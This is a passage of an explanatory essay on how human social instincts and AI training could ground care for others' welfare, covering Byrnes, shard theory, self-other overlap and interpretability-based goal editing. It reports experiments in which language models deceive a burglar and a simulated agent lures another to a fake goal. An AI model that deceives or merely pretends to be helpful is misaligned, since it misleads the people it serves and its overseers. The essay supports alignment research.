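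The mechanism also uses only part of what A understands about B. Byrnes thinks social instincts can respond directly only to what someone seems to feel, not to what they see or think. If A imagines B looking at a saxophone, no innate circuit uses that information, whereas there are innate circuits for pain, arousal and pleasure. The signal is therefore about how B feels, which is not quite the same as whether B is getting what it wants.

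### A circuit for compassion and spite

Knowing that B is in pain doesn't determine whether A should mind. Byrnes's main example of a social instinct, the "compassion / spite circuit", adds two more signals. One runs from friend (positive) to enemy (negative). The other is a brief burst of physiological arousal when A notices B, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes gives the circuit in words and diagrams, and a simple version in pseudocode would be:

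```
when the social attention reflex fires for B:
    turn attention away from A's own bodily signals
    set the concept finder's learning rate to 0
    feeling = output of the concept finder   # pleasure +, displeasure -
    liking  = friend/enemy signal for B      # friend +, enemy -
    stakes  = A's burst of arousal           # zero or more
    reward  = stakes * liking * feeling
```

Suppose B is pleased, with a feeling of 0.5, and the stakes are 1. If A likes B at 0.8, A's reward is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. If A sees B as an enemy, at −0.8, the same pleasure gives A −0.4, which is spite. If the enemy is in pain, at −0.5, A gets +0.4 and enjoys it. Doubling the stakes would double the reward. In Byrnes's example, a person may like a neighbour and a boss equally but react more strongly to the boss's mood.

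Byrnes has only a partial explanation of what sets the friend/enemy signal. If thinking about B tends to coincide with good things, such as B handing over food, the signal probably moves towards "friend". He expects many other innate circuits to affect it too.

Some evidence from animals suggests that helping depends on liking. Byrnes cites a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards them. He adds that this doesn't require his circuit, because rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. His theory also predicts that rats would go out of their way to harm rats they hate, which the squeak explanation wouldn't predict, but he found no clear evidence on whether they do.

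### Sympathy, approval and how they fail

In November 2025, Byrnes published two posts on what this circuit would do in everyday life. The first, *Social drives 1*, sorts the circuit's rewards by whether A sees B as a friend or an enemy and whether B is thinking about A.

| | B is not thinking about A | B is thinking about A |
|---|---|---|
| A sees B as a friend | Sympathy Reward: A wants B to be happy | Approval Reward: A wants B to think well of A |
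| A sees B as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: A wants B to suffer | Provocation Reward: A wants to pick fights with B |

Byrnes uses timing to explain how one circuit could produce both compassion and a desire for admiration, even though nothing in it represents what B's feelings are about. The reflex fires most strongly when B makes eye contact or calls A's name, and at those moments B is usually thinking about A. The feelings that A gets rewarded for are then mostly B's feelings about A.

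A can get Sympathy Reward just by believing that B is happy, even when B is absent, because the predictors act before the reward and not only after it. Byrnes uses a spider to explain why this matters. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, a person would learn to close their eyes to feel better. Closing them doesn't help, because believing that a spider is nearby is punishing too. Similarly, an agent that cared only about visible suffering could feel better by looking away.

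A harder way out remains, because the circuit rewards A for believing that B is well. Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to fire:

- A doesn't think about B at all.
- A thinks about B without seeing B as a person, for example by concentrating on a deformity or regarding B as an automaton.
- A sees B as an enemy.
- A sees B as unimportant.
- A wrongly believes that B is doing fine.

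Sympathy for someone who is suffering is unpleasant, so A has a motive to bring about any of these. Byrnes explains dehumanization this way, suggesting that people may come to see a victim as less than human partly because it makes the victim's suffering easier to bear. He finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests they do so because anxiety holds their attention and because they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

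People can also feel sympathy for things without feelings, such as teddy bears, and Byrnes puts Google engineer Blake Lemoine's efforts on behalf of the chatbot LaMDA in the same category. Even when B has feelings, Sympathy Reward gives A some reason to slip a perfect antidepressant into B's drink against B's wishes. Byrnes thinks people mostly don't want to do such things because Approval Reward discourages them. On its own, this kind of sympathy would be a risky objective because it would favour making B feel good over giving B what B wants.

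Approval Reward, the subject of *Social drives 2*, makes A want credit and avoid blame. It also makes A adopt the norms of people A admires, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and not 40-year-olds. Imagined approval is rewarding too, so Byrnes suspects that some people imagine how others see them 10,000 times a day, and that this is much of what we call pride. Imagined approval would give A some reason to behave well even when nobody will find out, although he expects this effect to be small. The same reward also encourages flattery and lying, because pleasing a listener is rewarding whether or not what A says is true.

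### Spite, unfamiliar minds and missing neurons

Byrnes argues that engineers could fix the friend/enemy signal at a positive value so that the AI never enjoys others' pain. This is his reply to the concern that a mechanism that supports cruelty as readily as kindness may be a poor model for a safe AI. He isn't worried that such an AI would fail to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims would be reason enough.

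But on his account, A can read a feeling in B only if A has a circuit for the same feeling, so an AI without spite might fail to recognise spite in people. He thinks designers may have to include some spite, at a very low level or perhaps only during training. The same problem applies to feelings such as hunger, pain and embarrassment. An AI without them would have nothing to supervise its predictors of those feelings, so engineers would have to build something like human feelings into it before it could read them in anyone else.

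Like Cannell's second proxy, the mechanism can go wrong when B isn't like A. Byrnes describes a conversation with an eight-year-old who begs him to watch while he beats the boss in a video game. Byrnes tells the boy he doesn't care, watches anyway, and then repeats that he doesn't care. The boy beams and thanks him. Winning excites the boy, so his world model assigns the same excitement to his audience.

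Byrnes says that people correct such defaults when they notice their predictions are wrong, and that they get better at this with age. But they often don't notice, especially if they give little attention to others or if the other person is too polite to complain. An AI would differ from us more than we differ from each other, so its defaults would probably be wrong more often. It might also have far more data for correcting them, but the data would help only if the AI had some reason to attend to its errors.

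Byrnes acknowledges that much of the neuroscience is conjecture. He calls the background, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the readout of others' feelings, and describes the specific circuits as "much more new and speculative". As far as he knows, nobody has yet found the friend/enemy neurons. Attention and readout do the most to solve the grounding problem, but they are also among the least settled steps, since he rewrote the parts on them in May 2026 to remove what he called errors and muddled thinking.

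A reader of *Social drives 1* raised envy of a friend, compassion for an enemy and private guilt as possible counterexamples. Byrnes answered each one, saying, for instance, that a person can switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two. The reader worried that Byrnes was adding new parts to the model as he went, and proposed experiments, including one that would measure facial muscles while people thought about a rival's good and bad sides. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, but doubted that the experiments were worth doing, because he could easily explain either result.

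That is a weakness, because a theory that fits every outcome of a behavioural test gains no support from the result. Byrnes is more hopeful about anatomical tests. Researchers could find the innate face detector, trace its signals to the cell groups that receive them, and study each group as a candidate for the social attention reflex. If none of the groups suppressed attention to the body, that would be evidence against his account, which no survey or facial measurement could provide.

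### Self-other overlap in language models

Engineers at AE Studio have tried something similar in artificial networks. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes how they trained language models to process statements about themselves and about others in more similar ways. They took the idea from studies of empathy in the brain, including findings that extreme altruists show more overlap between their responses to their own distress and to other people's.

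Their main test puts the model in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another contains an expensive one. The researchers tell the model that it wants to steal the expensive object and keep others from getting it. Bob then asks where the expensive object is, and the researchers count it as deception if the model sends him to the cheap one.

For training, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in who they are about. In one, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal the item and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They ran the model on both, recorded the activity $A_{\text{self}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$ at a chosen layer, and adjusted the model to reduce the mean squared difference

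$$L = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{other}} \rVert^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of activations compared. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested each resulting model on 250 versions of the scenario. They also tried two scenarios that were not in the training data, a treasure hunt and an escape room, and measured general ability with a benchmark called MT-Bench.

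| Model | Deception, burglar test | Deception, treasure hunt | Deception, escape room | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 99.7% | 98.8% → 59.2% | 7.26 → 7.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 8.81 → 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% → 2.7% | 99.6% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% | 8.96 → 8.50 |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. The training also did not erase the distinction between self and other. When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, the two smaller models still always identified where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95.2% of the time.

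These effects are large, and in the two bigger models they carried over to new scenarios. But the training may have taught the models only to tell Bob whatever they would tell themselves, which is narrower than concern for others. This habit produces honesty here because Bob and the model have the same object as their goal. If Bob were allergic to the model's favourite food, the same habit would lead it to recommend the wrong meal, much as the eight-year-old assumed that everyone shared his excitement.

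Carauleanu and colleagues also tested the method on simulated agents. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the real goal, and a red agent that didn't know would follow it. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the fake landmark. They then trained it to have similar internal activity whether or not the red agent was nearby, while keeping its movements close to what they had been. Afterwards it behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. This may be because it had become less responsive to the red agent altogether, which would prevent it from helping the red agent as well as from tricking it.

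The engineers don't have to find the right neurons, because they can write "yourself" and "Bob" into the prompt and already know what those words mean. In Byrnes's theory the overlap arises by itself and the brain has to protect it from later learning, whereas AE Studio's engineers impose it, and nothing in their language-model experiments protects it if training continues. Nothing in the training refers to pleasure or pain either, so the overlap is not one of feelings. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that later work could increase the overlap between how a model represents its own preferences and how it represents its users' preferences, which would be closer to the problem of A and B.

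More recent research has raised doubts about whether engineers can identify the representations that are supposed to overlap. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which takes inspiration from the method, calls it primarily intuition-driven and points out that it relies on correctly identifying how a model represents itself and others. *The Pain Axis* (2026) compared how 25 language models represent harm to whoever is about to reply with how they represent the other speaker's suffering. It found a consistent difference that word associations alone couldn't explain. The difference persisted when the researchers swapped the roles of user and assistant and when they gave the models other characters to play. It may therefore reflect whose turn it is to speak rather than any sense of self, and the tests couldn't settle which. If it reflects only turns, making "self" and "other" overlap would make the model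 represent the two speaking positions more similarly, but might not make it care more about the other speaker.

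## Letting values form around simple rewards

Cannell and Byrnes both think the brain has some way to connect its fixed objective to the thought of another person's happiness, but Alex Turner doubts it. In his view, innate circuits reward A for simple things that A can sense, and nothing innate finds A's concept of what B wants. A learns to care about B because B is often involved when A is rewarded. Turner developed this view with Quintin Pope in 2022, when Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University.

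### What the genome can reach

Turner argues in *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can specify connections from the eye, so they could build a detector for cute faces and have it trigger a reward, but they have no such access to learned concepts. He infers that they can't build a circuit that fires exactly when a person is thinking about their family, about cheating on their partner or about someone's higher status. People have strong feelings about all of these, so he concludes that the feelings must come from simpler ingredients, such as the brain's general layout, its learning rules and rewards tied to the senses.

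Turner argues that a circuit can't rely on a concept's position relative to other concepts. Edge detectors form in one visual area and shape detectors in another, so the concept of a person might reliably form somewhere beyond them. But Turner points out, much as Cannell did with echolocation, that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit that looked for the concept of a person in the usual relative position would miss it in them, yet they care about other people. A reader objected that nobody knows how these physical differences affect the concept. That is a fair criticism of Turner's confidence, but it gives no reason to expect a stable position.

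Other readers suggested tricks that would not need a position. The genome could store the face that a child sees most often, or the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid, and link them to reward. Turner accepted that genes could do this, but said it would probably not locate the learned concept of family. He said the same about imprinting, which relies on things an animal can see and so doesn't need access to the world model. Turner and Cannell both accept crude innate detectors, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. Cannell has the detector find a learned concept and give it control, whereas Turner has it deliver a reward.

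### How reward builds a value

Pope and Turner's shard theory describes what the reward then does. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile, which activates their reward centre. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to see the friend or tell a joke. If this happens often enough, it produces a lasting influence in favour of the friendship.

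Credit assignment could be very crude. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), describes a baby who gets a lollipop onto its tongue. The sugar triggers an innate reward circuit, which strengthens whatever computations have just become active. Those computations become more likely to run the next time the baby is in a similar situation.

Neither account gives equations, but a simple version of the rule is

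$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,R\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the activity of concept $i$, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection to the action just taken, $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ is again the learning rate. The reward is one number that goes to the whole network, so this rule, like matching by correlation, works wherever learning happens to put the concept.

### A child and a caregiver

On this theory, a child's love for a caregiver might develop as follows. A newborn finds milk, warmth and relief from pain rewarding. The caregiver is at first a collection of sights, sounds and smells, but these tend to occur together, so the child's world model learns to predict one from another. Eventually some pattern of activity in the model represents this particular person.

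When the child cries, its caregiver comes and feeds it. The reward strengthens every neural pattern that was active, including the one for the caregiver and perhaps one for a red blanket in the cot. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, each feed gives a reward of 1, and an active pattern has an activity of 1. After ten feeds, the caregiver pattern has gained 1.0, while the blanket pattern, which was active at only three of them, has gained 0.3. The child looks for the caregiver when it is hungry, and later when it is frightened or bored. It now makes decisions about her, although no innate circuit identified the neurons that represent her.

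So far the child only wants her nearby, and would keep her in the room even if she would rather sleep. For the child to care how she feels, some reward has to depend on how she feels. Suppose an innate circuit makes the sight of a smile rewarding. When the child hands her a toy and she smiles, the reward strengthens both "she is smiling" and "she is happy" as reasons to hand over toys. In time, the child may bring her a toy because it thinks she is sad.

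If two of her first ten smiles are polite, and the child can tell, "smiling" gains 1.0 and "happy" gains 0.8. Proxy matching with the same detector would have chosen the smile pattern and ignored the happiness pattern. Here both patterns influence the child, so a genuine smile is worth 1.8 to the child, a polite smile 1.0, and happiness without a smile 0.8.

This advantage may not last. Many learning algorithms, like the one in Byrnes's short-term predictors, respond only to the part of a signal that the learner didn't expect. Here, that means replacing $R$ in the rule with $R - \sum_j w_j c_j$. Since the smile predicts the reward perfectly, enough experience under this rule takes the weight on "smiling" to 1 and the weight on "happy" to 0. The correction that stops the child from valuing irrelevant things like the blanket also stops it from valuing her happiness. Shard theory doesn't settle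 which kind of rule the brain uses. Turner suspects that people are born with a crude form of credit assignment and use it to develop a better one, but he has said he wishes he knew how this works.

### Where the reward comes from

Byrnes accepts much of this. In a reply to *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, he lists chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani among thousands of things he likes, and says there obviously isn't a separate gene for each. But he objects to calling the innate reward circuitry "crude". He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

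On his account, each learned reaction also needs an innate signal to train it, as his short-term predictors do. In the example of the child, that signal is the reward for smiles, and the example works only if such a reward exists. Shard theory removes the need to find the concept of the caregiver's happiness, but it still needs a signal that depends on her happiness. That signal could come from the expressions and voices that Cannell describes or from the child's own feelings, as Byrnes proposes, so the three theories overlap more than their proponents' disagreements suggest.

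Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, suggests an older source for such signals. In the discussion of *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he points out that evolution built complex systems for regulating the body before it built a cortex. Even organisms without neurons look for food and avoid danger. The cortex senses the state of these older systems through interoception and learns to predict it. When a person sees a lion, for example, the older systems produce a bodily fear response, and the cortex learns to predict that response and plan around it. Kulveit argues that the cortex's concepts are therefore tied to the older goals from the start, which lets the genome specify things like sex or love for family fairly easily.

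Turner agreed that his essay should have said more about these older systems, but asked whether anyone knows that they give the genome access to abstract concepts. He also couldn't see how they would make love for family easier to specify. He thought that love might not need much help, though, since relatives are usually close enough to see or hear.

His doubt is reasonable. A's body registers A's own hunger and injuries, but it registers B's only if something about B already affects A's body, and explaining how that happens is most of the original problem. Kulveit's suggestion explains well why A is afraid for itself. To explain why A is afraid for B, it would need something like Byrnes's transient empathetic simulation.

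### What heritability shows

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks shard theory gives genes too small a role. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he calls it a relatively "Blank Slate" theory and argues that evidence from behaviour genetics contradicts it. He cites a meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. Growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect.

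Twin studies of values in particular point the same way. *Beyond culture and the family*, a review of all the published studies, reports significant heritability estimates from 24.5% to 85.7%. The values studied include "self-transcendence", which covers concern for other people.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. A simple way to estimate it from twins is

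$$h^2 \approx 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}}),$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between twins of that kind. If identical twins' scores for concern about others correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.3, the estimate is 0.4.

This calculation uses no information about how the brain works. Genes might wire up a concept of other people's welfare, make smiles more rewarding, or change how fast a child learns. One participant in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* noted that playing basketball seems to be heritable, perhaps mostly because height is. Low heritability would be equally uninformative about wiring. Genes build hands with five fingers, but the heritability of finger number is low because most differences come from accidents. Miller himself says that behaviour genetics explains variation in traits, not how they develop.

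Pope answered that he would have guessed genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory is mainly a claim about how genes can influence values. It probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

Miller also argues that if genes only set up a reward system before birth, their influence should fade with age. Instead, the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of prosocial behaviour rises between the ages of two and seven. Byrnes finds this unsurprising, because people need time to find the ways of living that suit them, and someone whose innate rewards predispose them to authoritarian politics may not hear an authoritarian argument until adulthood.

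Byrnes has a similar answer to Miller's evidence that genes influence the structure of the whole cortex. He thinks the large-scale wiring is innate, but the cortex still has to learn the detailed patterns. Engineers likewise choose how the layers of an artificial network connect before it learns anything. Miller's evidence does count against a theory in which everyone has the same few rewards, fixed at birth. Turner says he never held that view and sees no reason why reward circuits shouldn't vary with sex or age.

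Miller is more persuasive when he argues that our inability to imagine how genes could code for a fear of death is no evidence that they can't, since nobody can trace all the steps by which genes build a finger either. Turner replied that evolution can favour people who avoid death without creating a circuit that fires only at the thought of it. He imagined frogs that learn to recognise a dangerous undercurrent with no visible sign. Evolution might be unable to make them fear it directly, and biologists, who see only the many dangers that frogs do avoid, might never notice that this fear is missing.

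That makes the theory hard to test by watching behaviour. A reader of Turner's essay proposed looking for a gene whose only effect detectable without a brain scan is to change how people think about seeking power. Such a gene would be evidence that the genome has precise control over individual concepts, but it would be hard to show that the gene had no other effects.

### Raising an AI instead of searching it

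If shard theory is right, engineers who want an AI to care about people should choose its rewards and experiences well, and they don't need to search its network for a circuit. Pope made the case for copying human development in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. He compared human values to a painting that someone wants to reproduce without knowing which of its qualities matter. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but a second painter is more likely to reproduce the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. Similarly, he thinks an AI that forms its values as people do is more likely to acquire the parts of human values that nobody has thought to specify.

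Pope is also encouraged by how much people differ in altruism. As Turner reports the argument, choosing the most altruistic of 1,024 people takes only ten bits of selection, and that person would be far more altruistic than the median. Modest changes to genes and upbringing might therefore make a large difference to altruism. By contrast, people hardly differ in their ability to fly, as one would expect of a trait that is hard to improve. But choosing the most altruistic person requires measuring altruism reliably, which Cannell acknowledges is not possible from words and deeds alone.

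By late 2023, Pope was even more optimistic, arguing in an essay with Nora Belrose that AI is easy to control and putting the risk that it causes human extinction at about 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic. He agrees that innate human drives are simple compared with a large trained network, but doesn't see how that helps when nobody knows what they are. The choice of reward matters a great deal, since a Go program that learns to win at a superhuman level would learn to lose just as skilfully if its designers reversed the reward. He also questions how much control engineers gain by choosing an AI's experiences, since a person can work out something important while lying in bed staring into space. His more recent *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* still describes finding code that would produce good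 prosocial motives as an unsolved problem.

Turner has become less sure that the genome can't reach learned concepts. In 2022 he put the chance that it reaches several interesting ones at less than 4%, then 8%, then 3%. He lowered it to 3% partly because he read that chicks' pecking, which the ethologist Konrad Lorenz had considered innate, develops from movements they make inside the egg. In October 2024 he raised the figure to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method that lets engineers control which parts of a network learn from which data, and so roughly where the network learns something. Turner doesn't know whether genes steer learning in the cortex in a similar way, but he now thinks it is possible.

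## Finding the concept with interpretability tools and connecting it by hand

Evolution had to specify the connection before the brain had learned anything, but engineers can train A first, then pause it and inspect its network. By then the welfare representation, if there is one, has a definite location, and the engineers only have to find it in this one network. They can also check that A has formed the concept before connecting anything to it.

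Waiting may be safer here than in Cannell's design, where A may already be capable and selfish when its objective changes. Byrnes suggests that A could spend the first stage of training passively learning to predict its data. It might learn a lot about what people want before it had any goals to defend.

People can also provide the teaching signal that A lacks. Engineers can choose a few hundred scenes, find out how B was really doing in each and label them, whereas a built-in smile detector has to judge every scene on its own. If the engineers make a mistake, they can restore a saved copy of A and try again. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, compares the approach to teaching an alien what kindness means. If you could read the alien's mind, you could signal to it when it was thinking about kindness, instead of showing it many kind acts and hoping it drew the right lesson.

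### Three tools

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read a concept from a network's internal activity. A linear probe gives each neuron a weight and adds up the results. Suppose engineers record A's activity $h_i$ in many scenes, and label each scene $y_i = 1$ if B is doing well and $y_i = -1$ if it isn't. They then choose the weights $w$ and an offset $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i\,(w^{\top}h_i + b)\big).$$

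The sum reaches zero when the probe gets every scene right with some margin. Fitting the probe doesn't change A.

A *difference-of-means direction* uses the same labels but needs no fitting. The engineers average A's activity over the scenes where B is doing well, and subtract the average over the scenes where it isn't:

$$d = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}.$$

The readout for a new scene is $d^{\top}h$, which is high when A's activity points in that direction.

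A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild A's activity from a list of features, most of which are zero at any moment:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity and the second, as *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) explains, pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time. Engineers can then look at which scenes activate each feature and give it a name, such as "someone is smiling". They still have to decide which feature they want.

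### Finding B's welfare in A

Suppose A has finished training, and its three hidden units respond to four scenes as follows.

| Scene | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wins and smiles | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B loses and frowns | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B wins with its back turned | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B loses and smiles politely | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Unit 1 tracks B's welfare and unit 2 tracks whether B smiles. If the engineers use only the top two scenes, the difference of means is (0.8, 0.8, 0), which weights welfare and smiling equally. The readout is then 0.8 both when B wins with its back turned and when B loses and smiles politely.

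If the engineers use all four scenes, the smiles cancel out. The averages are (0.9, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), so the direction is (0.8, 0, 0). The readout is now 0.72 for the win with B's back turned and 0.08 for the polite smile. This works because the engineers chose scenes where the rival concepts differ, which requires them to have thought of the rivals.

The engineers can also test a direction before they use it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) points out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. If changing the activity also changes what the network does, the engineers have better reason to think the network uses that information. For instance, they could raise A's activity along $d$ and see whether A now expects B to ask for another game.

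### What to connect it to

Cannell would use interpretability tools to copy a circuit into the next agent. Other researchers have proposed using the concept in the same agent where engineers find it, but they disagree about what to connect it to.

John Wentworth's 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a method called "retarget the search". He assumes that a capable AI will develop a general process of searching for ways to reach goals, and that its concepts will resemble ours closely enough for us to recognise them. Engineers would have to find the search process and the concept they want it to pursue, then rewire the search to make that concept its goal.

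The method is attractive because engineers set the AI's goal directly, so they no longer have to worry that training has given it a different one. Wentworth expects that they would have to repeat the operation as training continues, and that they might have to write the goal in the AI's internal language if no single concept matches it. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He also thinks the method is too fragile to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

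Byrnes doesn't need to find a search process. His 2023 *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* is for an agent with a learned value function, which scores each thought according to the concepts in it. In a simple version,

$$V = \sum_i v_i\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is how active concept $i$ is in the thought and $v_i$ is the value the agent attaches to that concept. The engineers find whatever becomes active when A considers "human flourishing", give it a very high value and set the others to zero. Plans that bring the concept strongly to mind then appeal to A. Byrnes compares this to a person who becomes devoted to the moon after hearing someone they idolise praise it, and who would then be horrified by a plan to blow it up.

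An A that valued nothing else might forget to charge its battery, so Byrnes suggests letting the old values fade while A learns to value things that help people flourish. He accepts that these new values might eventually compete with the one the engineers added. The plan also leaves out the continual rewards that revise a person's desires throughout life, because they could overwrite the engineers' edit. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre because he has no strong reason to think it would work or fail.

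Herd groups both plans under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge". He argues that choosing a concept the system already has is more reliable than creating one with rewards, and that learning to predict the world gives the system better concepts to choose from. He adds a plan for an agent built around a language model, in which designers write the agent's goal in ordinary words. They don't have to locate anything in the network, because the words activate the concept and the agent's planning program keeps returning to those words. He would start with a goal like "do what I mean, and check with me", since people could then correct a poor choice.

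Thane Ruthenis's *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that engineers only have to understand an agent's world model. Many parts of the agent have to use it, so he expects it to store concepts in a consistent format. He also expects an agent that models others to have a concept of what they value. Engineers who found that concept could retrain the agent to pursue it. Alternatively, they could discard everything except the world model, to prevent the agent's old goals from interfering, and then train a new decision-making system on top or write one by hand.

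His 2025 *Research Agenda* goes further and tries to do without an agent. It aims for a world model in a symbolic language that people can read much as they read a large computer program. People would use the knowledge in it to solve alignment or other urgent problems themselves, so nobody would have to connect the concept of welfare to a machine's goals. Ruthenis considers the theory of learning high-level concepts from low-level data well developed. But he calls the problem of sorting raw data into suitable examples "basically greenfield", and the model doesn't exist yet.

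### Whether a planner has a place for a goal

Wentworth's plan fails if A has no separate goal to rewrite. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this in the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He considers general search a very specific theory of intelligence, with little evidence behind it. He also thinks search is too slow to account for most of a model's thinking. A model limited to $10^{15}$ calculations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of its skill would lie in coming up with those plans. Giving A a new goal would then only make it choose the kindest of, say, ten plans it had produced for some other purpose.

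Wentworth replied that good search methods use shortcuts, many of which don't depend on the goal. A program looking for a route through a maze can ignore the walls and measure the straight-line distance, which helps for any start and finish. He also described a colleague whose tasks had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Someone who can do all that must be able to direct the same thinking at very different goals. Shah agreed that an AI could have this structure, and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. He still expected real systems to depend more on skills specific to what they were trained on.

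Another participant gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose speed depends heavily on knowing which positions lead to a win. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible, much of that knowledge would be useless. Similarly, a retargeted A might want to help B but be much worse at it than at its old task. This is a serious problem if developers are competing with others who don't retarget their AIs, but less serious if A has time to learn.

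In the best-known experiment on the question, from 2023, Turner and colleagues studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training, so the network learned to head for that corner as well as for the cheese. The researchers found 11 channels, each a grid of neurons covering the maze, that tracked the cheese's location. They could draw the mouse to other places by editing activity in these channels, but only some of the time.

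The network held several copies of the cheese's location, and its goals changed with the situation, so there was no single representation to rewrite. The edit also changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, not its goal. A reader doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over an agent that makes complicated plans. One of the researchers agreed that retargeting was probably impractical for AGI, and said the main aim had been to understand how networks represent goals.

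### Whether a phrase finds the right concept

In Byrnes's plan, the engineers could find the concept by showing A videos and noting which neurons fire when somebody says "human flourishing". He acknowledges that the engineers might instead find the concept of a person saying those words. A network that learns from human language has to predict how people talk about welfare, and it may represent this separately from welfare itself. If A valued the wrong one, it might prefer a world where people constantly talk about flourishing.

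The remedy is the same as for B's polite smile. The engineers could include footage of people living well without mentioning it, and of a lecturer using the phrase to a bored class. Byrnes would also study when the candidate neurons fire and what they connect to. He avoids "I am being helpful" as a target partly because it is harder to check. The engineers would have to catch A being sincerely helpful, but A might behave the same way if it were only pretending.

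A reader of *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* argued that nobody can value something they can't perceive. If A can't tell a happy smile from a pained one, then caring about happiness means caring about upturned lips. A would also use its existing values to judge any proposed correction, so the mistake could persist. Byrnes replied that people can care about creatures too far away to ever observe. He is right that A doesn't have to see B's welfare to value it, but A does need a concept that distinguishes B's welfare from the usual signs of it.

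The right concept may also be vague. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* makes this objection to retargeting, and Byrnes himself describes "human flourishing" as a loose bundle of associations. He has since become more doubtful about installing such goals, writing in his 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that he doesn't know how to turn something complicated described in words into the goal of a ruthlessly goal-driven AI. He thinks he could install simple or concrete concepts, things that can be checked immediately, and things related to people's feelings. How B feels might therefore be a more practical target than everything B would want on reflection.

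### Rewards read from inside a network

Engineers have begun to use internal readouts as training rewards, which doesn't require finding a goal or a search process. In the most developed example, Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to stop a language model from hallucinating, or stating false things as fact. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

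A stronger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activity to predict these labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes then judged how well it had done. The reward was

$$R = \ell(x)\,s(x)\,g\big(f(x;\theta^{(0)})\big),$$

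where $x$ is the response, $\ell$ and $s$ are scores for being readable and on topic, and $g$ is the probe. The probe read a frozen copy of the original network, $\theta^{(0)}$, while the model in training changed. The readout therefore stayed attached to the same representation, although it couldn't improve as the model learned.

The finished system was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims on its own, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more careful. Its scores on standard tests barely changed. The rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for having Gemini check everything.

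Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with asking Gemma to grade its own corrections. When each method chose from 256 attempts, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. The network evidently held information that its grades didn't reflect, which is a good reason to look inside. But the probes could learn from reliable labels because a web search can often settle whether a claim is true, and a web search can't settle whether B is getting what it wants.

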